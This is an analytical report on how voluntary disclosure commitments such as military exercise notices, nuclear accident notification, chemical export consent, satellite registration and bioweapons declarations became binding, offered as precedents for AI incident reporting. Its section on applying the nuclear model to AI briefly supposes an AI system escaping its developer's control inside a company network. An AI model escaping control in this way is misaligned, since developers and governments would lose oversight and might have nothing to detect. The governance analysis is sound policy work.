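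The rules still allowed some secrecy. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state, and countries could keep inspectors out of military installations and other sensitive points. Exercises called without warning to the troops involved were exempt from the 42 days' notice. American officers carried out the first inspection, near Minsk, in August 1987.

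The Stockholm agreement also restricted exercises slightly. A state could not hold one with more than 40,000 troops unless it had announced it by 15 November of the previous year, and exercises above 75,000 required another year's notice. A government could still hold an exercise of any size if it planned far enough ahead. *Accord at Stockholm*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls the Stockholm agreement the first arms control agreement since the SALT II treaty on nuclear weapons, which the superpowers signed in 1979.

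On 17 November 1990 the CSCE states adopted the Vienna Document, which kept the Stockholm measures and added others, mainly a yearly exchange of information on the organisation, manpower and major equipment of each country's forces. Neighbours could then compare an army's notice of an exercise, which covered its plans for some of its troops, with data on the whole army.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 1990 |
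|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Threshold for notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Observers | Optional | Obligatory from 17,000 troops | Obligatory from 17,000 troops |
| Inspection | None | Up to three a year, no refusal | Up to three a year, no refusal |
| Yearly data on forces | None | None, only a calendar of exercises | Yes |
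| Status | Political, on "a voluntary basis" | Politically binding | Politically binding |

Abbott and colleagues rate agreements on precision, obligation and delegation. Between 1975 and 1990, the rules on notice of military exercises became much more precise. Obligation rose only from a voluntary basis to a firmer political one. Delegation stayed close to zero, since states inspected each other and no independent body ruled on disputes.

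### The treaty negotiated alongside

A legally binding agreement did follow, but it covered conventional forces rather than confidence-building measures. In January 1989 the CSCE states agreed to hold two sets of talks in Vienna. Talks among all 35 states on further confidence-building measures produced the Vienna Document. Talks among the 23 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact on their conventional forces produced the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which they signed two days after the CSCE adopted the Vienna Document.

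The CFE Treaty limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. It had its own data exchanges and inspections, and states destroyed or converted tens of thousands of weapons to comply. But the promise to announce exercises did not become part of this treaty. It remained in a separate document that was politically but not legally binding, so the European case is an example of a voluntary commitment leading to a legally binding one only if the earlier measures helped to make the treaty possible.

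There is some evidence that the CSCE's notice measures helped lead to the CFE treaty. The CSCE's concluding document from Vienna placed the CFE talks "within the framework of the CSCE process." The talks used the zone that Brezhnev had conditionally offered in 1981 and the Madrid meeting had adopted in 1983, both before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. When the talks opened in March 1989, Soviet officers had been receiving foreign inspectors for more than a year. Pierre von Arx's *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control* (2012) describes the treaty and the Vienna Document as complementary and mutually reinforcing, but that concerns how they worked together once both existed.

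The rival explanation is that both agreements followed from Gorbachev's change in Soviet policy. The timing supports this. NATO proposed inspections in January 1984, but Moscow accepted them only in 1986, after the Geneva summit between Reagan and Gorbachev had spurred the Stockholm talks. Separate talks on reducing forces in central Europe ran from 1973 to 1989 without an agreement, so more than a decade of exercise notices had not been enough to produce a treaty. Gorbachev also accepted intrusive inspections in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, although no comparable history of voluntary notices had preceded it.

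The second explanation better accounts for when agreement came. Brezhnev's government, which would not say how many soldiers were taking part in Zapad 81, is unlikely to have signed the CFE Treaty after a few more years of practice. The earlier measures probably made the treaty quicker to negotiate once Moscow wanted one, because the diplomats already had a forum, an agreed zone and a tested method of inspection. A single case cannot show how much time this saved. Blackwill and Legro's *Constraining Ground Force Exercises of NATO and the Warsaw Pact* reports that some critics dismissed such measures as "arms control junk food."

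### The end of the treaty

The CFE Treaty broke down even though it was legally binding. Its limits were designed for two opposing alliances, one of which dissolved in 1991. The parties signed an updated version in 1999, but NATO members declined to ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and completed its withdrawal on 7 November 2023, under a clause that allowed any party to leave with 150 days' notice. The NATO states in the treaty responded by suspending it.

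The Vienna Document has outlasted the treaty, at least formally. Its current version, from 2011, requires notice of exercises involving at least 9,000 troops. After a ministerial meeting in December 2020, 43 of the OSCE's 57 states declared that they wanted to update it, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*. This was not enough because the OSCE works by consensus.

In February 2022 Russia moved troops into Belarus for a joint exercise and claimed that their numbers would stay within the Vienna Document's thresholds. NATO put the Russian force at about 30,000. Ukraine used a procedure in the document to ask Russia to explain its military build-up near the border, and Russia did not answer within the 48 hours allowed. On 24 February it invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus. European governments had designed their first confidence-building measures to guard against an attack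 under cover of an exercise. The measures did not prevent this one, although Russia's failure to answer gave other governments one more warning. The proposed update to the document has not been adopted, so the 2011 text still applies, and it contains no penalty for a state that ignores it.

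## Notification of nuclear accidents

Governments moved from voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents to a treaty in 20 months, whereas European governments never made their promise to announce military exercises legally binding. The treaty repeats parts of the guidelines almost word for word. It is the closest precedent for reporting AI incidents, because it requires a government to tell others about a failure that it may prefer to hide.

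### The 1985 guidelines

The Three Mile Island reactor accident in Pennsylvania in 1979 revived interest in warning other countries of such accidents. The United States, the Netherlands and Sweden asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear energy, to have a convention drafted. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), governments expected treaty talks to take a long time, so they chose to start with advisory norms that might later serve as the basis for a binding text. Supporters of confidence-building measures propose the same sequence for AI.

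The IAEA published its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (INFCIRC/321) in January 1985. Experts and observers from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union, took part in the meetings that produced them. The guidelines suggested that neighbouring states agree to report any actual or potential release of radioactive material that might cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance". Neighbours would name contact points available around the clock, test the lines often, and agree in advance which language to use. They would also exchange data on their plants and emergency plans, and hold joint exercises.

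The guidelines had little chance to make a difference. They imposed no duty, since they only described what neighbouring countries might put into an agreement, and the Chernobyl accident happened 15 months later. Some European countries had agreements on speedy notification, but they had been signing them since 1977, so the early ones could not have resulted from the guidelines.

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. On 28 April radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Swedish officials soon suspected a Soviet source. Soviet television announced the accident that evening in a few sentences. By then the radioactive cloud had been drifting over other countries for at least a day, and the Soviet government had not warned any of them.

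Even a government that followed the guidelines might have had an excuse not to notify other countries. The practical test for immediate notice was whether a plant's emergency planning zone reached into a neighbouring country. Such zones usually extend for some tens of kilometres, and Chernobyl was several hundred kilometres from the nearest foreign border. The experts had advised against basing plans on a single reference accident, but they had not prepared for one that contaminated much of a continent.

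### A treaty in five months

On 14 May Gorbachev called for an international regime for the safe development of nuclear power. A week later the IAEA's board decided to convene experts to draft two conventions, one on notification and one on emergency assistance. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed both texts on 15 August. The agency's General Conference adopted them on 26 September, and the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) entered into force on 27 October. Entry into force required the consent of only three states, and a signature counted as consent unless the state signed subject to ratification.

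The drafters could work this quickly partly because the guidelines had already settled much of the content.

| | Guidelines, 1985 | Convention, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Advice for agreements between neighbours | Legally binding |
| Who receives notice | Neighbouring states | Any state the release may physically affect, and the IAEA |
| Reportable event | A release that might cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" | Nearly the same wording |
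| Practical test | The plant's emergency planning zone crosses the border | None |
| Data exchanged before any accident | Plant details, emergency plans, population | Contact points only |
| Joint planning and exercises | Recommended | Left to optional agreements |
| Disputes | No procedure | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but states may opt out |

The convention required that more recipients be notified, which was the obvious lesson of Chernobyl, but it dropped the more demanding parts of the guidelines. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) includes the record of the drafters' last meeting, in which Argentina's expert complained that the draft left out many of the earlier recommendations, especially those on reportable events and joint planning. Iran's expert had proposed mentioning advance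 emergency planning in the article on optional agreements, but withdrew the proposal when the American expert objected. Austria's expert described the compromise as "at a comparatively low level".

Some of what the drafters dropped came back later in non-binding form. Since 1989 the IAEA has published a manual on how to carry out the convention, and it runs a 24-hour warning centre. In 2005 it tested the system with a simulated emergency at the Cernavoda plant in Romania. The binding text thus depends on a good deal of soft law to work.

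The commitment became binding because of Chernobyl rather than experience with the guidelines. The American expert told the final meeting that his government had made a proposal in 1981, but that other countries had not been ready for such conventions until the last few months. The guidelines probably affected how quickly the commitment became binding and how it was worded. However, having a text ready was not always enough. The IAEA had also developed codes on the safe design and operation of nuclear plants, starting in 1974, yet governments did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994, eight years after the accident. Governments may have accepted the commitment to give warning of accidents so much sooner because it requires nothing of them until they have one, whereas the Convention on Nuclear Safety concerns how they run their reactors every day.

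### What triggers a notice

The duty to notify falls on the state where the accident happens, even if a private company owns the plant. It applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed a border, or may cross one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The convention lists the facilities and activities it covers, including reactors, waste sites, the transport of nuclear fuel, and the use of radioactive power sources in spacecraft.

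The state must then act in two steps. It has to notify the affected states and the IAEA "forthwith" of the accident, its nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. After that it must "promptly" supply whatever information it has that would help them limit the harm:

- the facility involved, and the known or assumed cause
- the quantity, composition and height of the release
- weather conditions and radiation measurements
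- protective measures around the site
- how the release is likely to develop

The convention sets no notification deadline in hours or days, as some recent statutes on AI incidents do. The IAEA passes each notice on to other governments, including those outside the treaty. An affected state may ask for more information, and the state of origin must respond as far as is "reasonably practicable". The convention gives neither the IAEA nor other parties a right to inspect the site. On the scales Abbott and colleagues use, obligation rose sharply between 1985 and 1986, but delegation rose only a little.

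The wording became hardly more precise, because the drafters never defined "radiological safety significance". The Dutch expert pointed out that the state with the accident would decide both whether a release was significant and whether it was likely to reach another state. Switzerland's expert observed that European countries had applied the same international radiation standards very differently after Chernobyl, so they would probably interpret this phrase differently too. Canada and Portugal also wanted a clearer definition.

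Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed a more objective trigger, which would also have required a state to give notice whenever an accident led it to take emergency measures to protect its own population. Other governments could observe an evacuation but not a judgement about significance. Opponents said that the proposal went beyond the drafters' mandate. Italy refused to join the consensus on the convention's scope, and the Netherlands accepted the text on the understanding that it implicitly covered such accidents. Australia wanted states to read the phrase with a presumption in favour of notice, but the treaty contains neither the Dutch nor the Australian reading.

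### The exception for nuclear weapons

Most of the experts wanted the convention to cover every nuclear accident, including those involving weapons. Until the day before the final meeting, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, even an implicit one, for national security reasons. He also argued that weapons accidents posed too small a risk to the public to need detailed rules. India's expert replied that if such accidents were so unlikely, the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report and therefore no reason to refuse.

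The compromise was Article 3, which says that states "may notify" others of accidents that the convention does not otherwise cover. The American, British, Chinese and Soviet experts indicated that their governments would report weapons accidents with effects abroad. These were politically binding promises at most. Japan's expert hoped that governments would treat the article as a legal obligation, but its wording does not support that. In a commentary reprinted by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, Berthold Moser calls the omission of weapons accidents from mandatory notification regrettable and attributes it to the nuclear powers' refusal to accept international rules on their weapons.

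The exception does not extend to military reactors, because the convention covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located". Switzerland's expert welcomed this as the first time a multilateral agreement had covered military nuclear facilities. However, France's expert said that governments implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger national security.

### Fukushima and the ruthenium cloud

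On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan informed the IAEA the same day. The following week the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo to seek faster and more detailed information. In April the plant's operator released about 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea complained that it had received no warning. Japan maintained that the water posed no significant danger, and the convention leaves that judgment largely to the state of origin.

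Fukushima was an easy test of whether a government would report an accident, because Japan could not have hidden a disaster that was on television around the world. A harder test came in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across much of Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* reports an estimated release of 250 terabecquerels, probably the largest accidental release ever from civilian reprocessing of nuclear fuel. The cloud contained almost no other radioactive substances, which suggested that it came from a reprocessing plant rather than a reactor. Weather models pointed to the southern Urals in Russia, where the Mayak nuclear complex stands. Russian authorities repeatedly denied that Mayak was involved, and no country has acknowledged causing the release.

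The denials do not by themselves prove a breach of the convention. According to *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*, the highest concentration the European networks reported was 145 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air, or about one radioactive decay every seven seconds. The state of origin could have argued that such a release had no radiological safety significance abroad. The trigger that Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed in 1986 might still have required notification, but only if the state had taken visible measures to protect people near the plant.

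The IAEA had to ask European networks for their measurements. In 1986, Argentina's expert had complained that the drafters left out an article obliging affected states to send such data to the agency. The networks, many of which date from the years after Chernobyl, still collected evidence that the state of origin did not control, which the convention could not do.

The Soviet Union had no treaty duty to report the Chernobyl accident, but it admitted the accident on the day Sweden detected the radioactive cloud, which was far too large to deny. In 2017, no country admitted to an accident, even though well over a hundred, including Russia, were parties to a treaty requiring notification. Two events cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that whether a government admits an accident depends more on how much others can already see than on whether the law requires it.

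Governments have continued to join the treaty. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* page lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations. According to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, the UN Environment Programme was proposing similar conventions for chemical accidents as early as 1987.

### Applying the model to AI

Writers on AI have so far borrowed little from the convention itself. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites it when proposing a UN-centred system for AI. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) cites the US nuclear regulator's incident investigation programme, a domestic system in which operators answer to an agency rather than governments answering to each other.

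*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed work on when an AI incident should prompt an international response. It lists the IAEA's 1986 rules among its precedents but relies more on public health and finance. Of the ten incidents it tests against eight criteria, five qualified for international coordination, two for a lower level of alert, and three for no international response. One of those three concerned military AI targeting, which the framework excludes where existing rules exempt military uses. AI incident reporting could therefore have a gap much like the one for nuclear weapons.

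Gomez and colleagues' criteria address the vague threshold in two ways. Some events, such as the theft of model weights or a developer's loss of control over a system, call for immediate escalation even if no one has yet been harmed. Gomez and colleagues base this on World Health Organization rules that oblige governments to report any case of smallpox. For other events, they point to EU rules for banks and other financial firms, which use measurable thresholds such as an outage that affects more than 100,000 clients or lasts over 24 hours. Either approach would leave a government less room for argument than the phrase "radiological safety significance" does, or than an alert between Washington and Beijing with no agreed threshold would.

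The nuclear model is designed for accidents with a definite start and location, so it fits some AI harms badly. Gomez and colleagues describe harms that build up across millions of conversations. OpenAI, for instance, has reported that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single conversation would justify notifying another government, so Gomez and colleagues suggest that regulators watch for abnormal changes in the rate of harm.

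Detection is a more serious problem for rival governments. Sweden learned of Chernobyl from its own instruments, and European laboratories could trace the ruthenium without Russia's help. If someone steals a model's weights, or a system escapes its developer's control inside a company's network, other countries may have nothing to measure. A duty to report such incidents would depend on the state's honesty even more than the nuclear convention does, unless someone outside the company, such as an embedded evaluator, could also report them.

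## Notices of chemical exports and satellite launches

Chernobyl led governments to adopt a treaty on nuclear accidents within five months. Two other voluntary notice schemes, one for exports of hazardous chemicals and one for objects launched into space, became treaties without such an emergency, and each took about 13 years. In both cases, governments based the treaty on a procedure that many of them already followed.

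### Prior informed consent for chemicals

In the early 1980s a company could export a pesticide that its own government had banned, and the importing country might never learn of the ban. Many importing countries also lacked the means to assess the risks themselves. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) responded in 1985 with a voluntary code of conduct on pesticides. In 1987 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) followed with the London Guidelines on exchanging information about chemicals in trade. In 1989 the two organisations added a prior informed consent procedure to both texts, so that importing states could refuse a chemical as well as learn about it.

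Peter Hough, in a study of the later treaty, writes that the FAO code was inspired by the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. But the leak happened at a factory, so an export notice would not have prevented it, and the treaty came 14 years after the leak.

That treaty is the Rotterdam Convention, which governments adopted in September 1998. The simpler of its two procedures is export notification, which applies when a company wants to export a chemical that its government has banned or severely restricted. The government must notify the importing state, which has to acknowledge the notice, but the notice does not stop the shipment. If no acknowledgement arrives within 30 days, the exporter's government must send a second notice and make reasonable efforts to see that it arrives, according to an FAO guide.

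Prior informed consent goes further, but it applies only to chemicals on a common list, Annex III of the treaty:

1. A government that bans or severely restricts a chemical for health or environmental reasons notifies the treaty's secretariat.
2. Once governments in two different regions have done so, a committee of experts checks their notifications against the treaty's criteria and may recommend the chemical for the list.
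3. The conference of all the parties decides by consensus whether to list it.
4. Each party receives a guidance document on the chemical and replies that it will accept imports, refuse them or accept them on conditions.
5. The secretariat circulates the replies, and exporting governments must make sure that their companies respect them.

Participation in the Rotterdam Convention was wide before the treaty had legal force. Governments ran its procedure voluntarily from 1998 until it entered into force in February 2004, and over 170 countries named national authorities in that period, according to a history of the negotiations on the convention's website. The treaty had 167 parties in 2025, so legal force did not bring in more countries. However, wide participation has not ensured prompt replies. At the 2025 conference, several parties were still urging importing countries to send overdue ones.

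### Why exporters accepted binding rules

Governments at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro called for a binding treaty on prior informed consent by 2000. Negotiators started in March 1996 and finished in March 1998, two years early.

Exporters had several reasons not to resist. In the early 1990s, members of the US Congress had proposed banning exports of pesticides that the United States did not allow at home. Prior informed consent was a much milder rule, because a company could still sell to any country that agreed to buy. A 1992 European Community regulation had also made the procedure compulsory for European exporters, who stood to gain if their foreign competitors had to follow it too.

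The treaty's terms also protected exporters. A government that refuses a listed chemical must refuse it from every country and stop its own companies from making it for domestic use, so it cannot use the procedure to shield local producers. Exporting states could keep a product off the list by withholding consensus. These terms probably made binding rules easier to accept, but the consensus rule later kept the treaty from covering some of the chemicals it was meant for.

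### How a few states block the list

Annex III began with 27 chemicals and had 56 according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) on that year's conference. The best-known chemical missing from the list is chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only type of asbestos that still has much commercial importance. The parties agreed in 2006 that chrysotile met all the criteria for listing but have failed to list it since.

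The countries that object to listing chrysotile asbestos under the Rotterdam Convention have changed over time. In 2011 they included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam, according to the Insurance Journal. In 2023 they were Russia, Kazakhstan, Zimbabwe, India, Kyrgyzstan and Pakistan, according to *UN Convention Defiled* by the anti-asbestos campaigner Laurie Kazan-Allen. Six parties objected again in 2025. A medical expert called an earlier refusal "the tyranny of the minority" in Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances*.

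If chrysotile were listed, exporters would only have to respect the decisions of importing countries, so any country that wanted the asbestos could still buy it. The objectors seem to fear that the label would reduce sales. Several developing countries made a similar argument about pesticides in 2025, saying that private certification bodies treat listing as a sign that a product is highly hazardous. Observers replied that the main certifiers already classed the chemicals under discussion as hazardous. Even so, governments with a product to sell saw a duty to share information as potentially harmful.

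Attempts to remove the veto have failed. In 2017 trade unions backed a proposal to allow listing by a 75 per cent vote, but the governments that had blocked the listing of asbestos blocked this too, according to the campaigning magazine Hazards. In 2023 some parties proposed a new annex for chemicals that had failed to win consensus. The annex would have applied only to countries that ratified it, but the proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority it needed. In 2025 the conference listed two pesticide products and failed to agree on eight other entries, including mercury and the weedkiller paraquat. Those eight go to the next conference, which is expected to meet in Panama City in April 2027 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

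The treaty thus made the procedure binding, but any party can stop it from applying to a new chemical, even if the expert committee finds that the chemical meets the criteria. On Abbott and colleagues' scales, obligation rose sharply but the parties delegated little authority, which helps to explain the result.

### A public register of satellites

The voluntary scheme for satellites began on 20 December 1961, when the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 1721 B. The resolution called on states that launch objects into orbit or beyond to "furnish information promptly" for a public registry, but did not specify what information.

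The United States made the first submission in March 1962, listing 72 objects, and said that the registry's value would depend largely on whether others cooperated. The Soviet Union submitted information the same year, and later added the satellites it had launched before the resolution. But *Critical issues related to registration of space objects* (Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell, 2018) lists eight Soviet objects that Moscow probably left out on purpose. Six were planetary missions that failed in Earth orbit, and two were space weapons tests in 1966.

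The registry became a treaty obligation largely because of concern about compensation. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object is liable for damage it causes, but a victim can only make a claim after finding out whose object it was. Von der Dunk (2003) writes in *The Registration Convention* that one major aim of registration was to make objects easier to identify. He describes a bargain in which countries with space programmes wanted others to return their astronauts and spacecraft, and countries without such programmes wanted compensation for damage.

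The Registration Convention entered into force in September 1976, and the Soviet Union ratified it in 1978. Di Pippo, then director of the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), writes in *Registration of Space Objects with the United Nations Secretary-General* (2016) that the treaty's list of required information reflected what governments had been submitting for 15 years. States that already used the earlier registry could therefore switch to the new register with little change to their routines.

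Article IV of the United Nations' *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* requires a state to give the UN:

- the name of the launching state or states
- a designator or registration number for the object
- the date and place of launch
- basic facts about the orbit, namely its period, its tilt, and its highest and lowest points
- the object's "general function"

The treaty is weaker than the resolution on timing because it requires governments to submit the information "as soon as practicable" instead of "promptly". Jakhu and colleagues found about 140 satellites that governments had registered at least ten years late.

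### What counts as a "general function"

Jakhu and colleagues call the entry on function the most abused part of the treaty. They give these examples of what governments have written:

| State | Satellite | Function given to the UN |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Photographic reconnaissance satellite, 2013 | "practical applications and uses of space technology such as weather or communications" |
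| Soviet Union | Military satellites | "Investigation of the upper atmosphere and outer space" |
| Russia | Meridian, 2010 | "assignments on behalf of the Ministry of Defence" |
| China | Yaogan 19, a military reconnaissance satellite, 2013 | "remote sensing" |
| France | Elisa electronic intelligence satellites | Listening microsatellites |

The American entry suggests a weather satellite more than a spy satellite. Jakhu and colleagues say that no party has ever declared a military function, although the French entry comes close. Yet the United Nations' *Study on the application of confidence-building measures in outer space* (1993) reported about 300 working satellites, more than half of which had military or national security missions.

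The UN has no authority to question a satellite's registration. In January 2013 North Korea registered a satellite and stated its purpose as surveying crops, forests and natural disasters, and the UN seems to have recorded that purpose without inquiry. The treaty also has no procedure for settling disputes about registration.

Outsiders can check a satellite's orbit more easily than its function. The United States publishes tracking data on many objects, and amateur astronomers follow some of those it leaves out. Jakhu and colleagues compared the register with these sources and found that most orbits matched very well. The main exceptions were secret American satellites. The treaty does not say when the orbital data must be correct, so the United States has registered some of these satellites in an orbit they occupied for only a few hours on the way up. Governments have therefore reported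 orbits, which others could measure, more accurately and precisely than functions, which others had to infer.

### How complete the register is

By July 2017, governments had registered 94.6 per cent of the satellites and other payloads launched before 2015, according to Jakhu and colleagues. UNOOSA's *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023) reported 15,550 registered satellites out of almost 17,000, or about 92 per cent. By early 2026 the registered share had fallen to about 85 per cent, according to UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*.

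Part of the decline is due to late registration. UNOOSA (2026) announced a record 2,636 registrations for 2025, but the number of launches grew faster. The Journal of Space Commerce's *Record Launches and Broadband Growth Propel Global Space Economy to $429 Billion* (2026) gives an industry count of 4,434 satellites launched that year. The two figures do not give a compliance rate, because some of the 2025 registrations were for earlier launches, but they imply that the backlog of unregistered satellites grew by about 1,800 in a year.

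Secrecy explains few of the older gaps in satellite registration. Governments usually register their secret satellites but give an uninformative description under "general function." Jakhu and colleagues examined 326 unregistered payloads launched before 2014 and classed only 17 as probable deliberate omissions. They attributed 71 to accident and 51 to disputes or confusion over who was responsible for registering the payload. For example, France launched the satellite Protostar 1 in 2008 for the American subsidiary of a Bermuda company, and none of the three governments registered it.

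The treaty has had no obvious effect on how many satellites governments register. Di Pippo found that no more than 14 functional objects went unregistered in any year between 1957 and 2010, including the nearly two decades before the treaty. Late registrations make the early years look better than they did at the time, but there is no sign of a jump in 1976. Governments outside the treaty can still use the voluntary register. According to Di Pippo, no state had told the UN that it saw a legal difference between objects on the voluntary register and those on the treaty register.

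Jakhu and colleagues go further and argue that resolution 1721 B has become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. Their evidence is that many governments have registered satellites under the resolution for decades. But custom also requires governments to act in the belief that the law obliges them to, and a government might register a satellite only because doing so takes almost no effort.

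### What governments could keep to themselves

The Rotterdam Convention requires a notice only after a government has banned or severely restricted a chemical. It does not require governments to test what their companies sell abroad, so a government that never examines a chemical has nothing to report. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, only a small fraction of chemicals on the market have had their risks assessed. A duty to disclose an AI model's dangerous capabilities would have the same weakness unless developers also had to test for them.

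The Registration Convention does not require notice before a launch. A government need not say what sensors a satellite carries, how well they work or what they are watching. The treaty also does not cover weapons fired at satellites from Earth if the weapons never enter orbit. China destroyed one of its own satellites with such a weapon in 2007, and the United States did the same in 2008. Neither country had to report the weapon. The United States told the UN that its satellite was no longer in orbit, without giving a reason, while China did not report its loss.

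## Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which entered into force in 1975, bans its parties from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons and requires them to destroy any they hold, according to a summary by the United Nations (2025). Compliance has been hard to verify from the start, because nobody outside a laboratory can see whether its staff are growing bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and the treaty gives nobody a right to inspect one. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

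The parties to the convention could not tell whether others were obeying the ban, so in 1986 they tried to address this with politically binding yearly declarations. Unlike in the earlier cases, the legally binding treaty came before the disclosure commitments.

### What governments declare

The parties review the treaty at a conference about every five years. At the 1986 conference, they agreed to exchange four kinds of information to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", according to *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), by the treaty's small UN secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit. Experts from 39 countries worked out the details in 1987. Each government sends the UN its declaration for the previous calendar year by 15 April, and all the other parties can read it.

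The 1991 conference expanded the system and added a cover sheet on which a government can state that it has nothing, or nothing new, to declare. The 2011 conference made smaller revisions and dropped one form. *Confidence Building Measures*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists the six that remain.

| Form | What a government reports | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with very high safety standards, or that specialise in permitted work related to the treaty | 1986 |
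| A, part 2 | National biological defence programmes | 1991 |
| B | Outbreaks of disease that depart from the normal pattern | 1986 |
| C | Efforts to publish research and promote its use | 1986 |
| D | Contacts between scientists | 1986, dropped in 2011 |
| E | Laws and regulations | 1991 |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | 1991 |
| G | Vaccine production plants | 1991 |

Almost all the activities that governments declare are lawful. Only Form F covers offensive programmes, and it covers only past ones. No form has a place to declare a current weapons programme, and a government that declared one would be admitting that it had broken the treaty.

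### Who files and who reads

Seventeen governments filed a return in 1987. The number rose to 52 in 1996, fell to 35 in 2003 and reached 92 in 2021, the first year half the parties took part. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, gives 106 returns for 2023 and a record 113 for 2024. The treaty now has 189 parties.

Practical help seems to explain much of the recent growth. Before 2006, UN officials had no explicit authority to remind a government that its return was late. Daniel Feakes, who heads the support unit, told delegates in August 2025 that the unit had run 55 training events since 2022. The number of parties that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Feakes warned that progress could reverse if the voluntary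 contributions that pay for most of this work stopped. In many countries, the official who prepares the return has no legal power to demand information from other institutions.

Each government decides whether to make its return public. *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, reports that only 31 of 104 returns were public in 2023, excluding duplicate versions. By August 2025, 35 per cent of the returns for 2023 were public.

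Governments have access to all the returns but make little use of them. In a survey of about 60 officials at a workshop in late 2024, the support unit found that 29 per cent never looked at other countries' returns, 30 per cent hardly ever did, and 7 per cent did so regularly. The returns were even harder to read until 2006, when the UN still printed them in a volume that typically ran to more than 1,000 pages, in a mixture of six languages and without translation. The support unit has no mandate to analyse what governments write.

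Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, 38 of whom worked on or with national delegations. Many worried about false or missing information in the returns. Some errors are innocent, since governments disagree about what counts as biological defence and often lack the staff to check their own data. But interviewees thought governments were unlikely to report anything incriminating, or anything that others could not already find out. Nobody is formally responsible for asking a government to explain a return that looks wrong. Shearer and colleagues did not compare the returns with other evidence, so they could not establish how many were false.

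The interviewees also thought parts of the forms were out of date. Scientists can now do important work on dangerous organisms in laboratories with lower safety levels, which a return may leave out. Outbreak reports and scientific papers usually appear online long before a government files its return.

The parties disagree about whether they have to file returns. Some interviewees read "politically binding" as an obligation, while others saw the returns as wholly voluntary. In August 2025 several delegations proposed making returns mandatory, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025). Mandatory filing would probably bring in more returns, but the history of the Soviet declarations suggests that it would not make them more truthful.

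### The Soviet declarations

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then expanded its own biological weapons programme, which the convention banned. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that the government set up in 1973. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, and its scientists prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no inspector had the right to visit the site.

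The Soviet Union, and later Russia, has filed a return every year since 1987. The support unit counts Soviet returns as Russian, which makes Russia one of only nine countries that filed every year from 1987 to 2021. Russia's delegate cited this record in August 2025 and added that his country volunteers more than the forms require. Russia is therefore among the best performers by the usual measure of success, the number of returns, even though the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

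The forms made deception easy. The 1986 measure on laboratories covered work for "permitted purposes", so a government could present a weapons institute as a centre for vaccine research, or leave it out, and other governments had no right to visit and check. Until Form F was introduced in 1991, governments did not have to say whether they had run an offensive programme.

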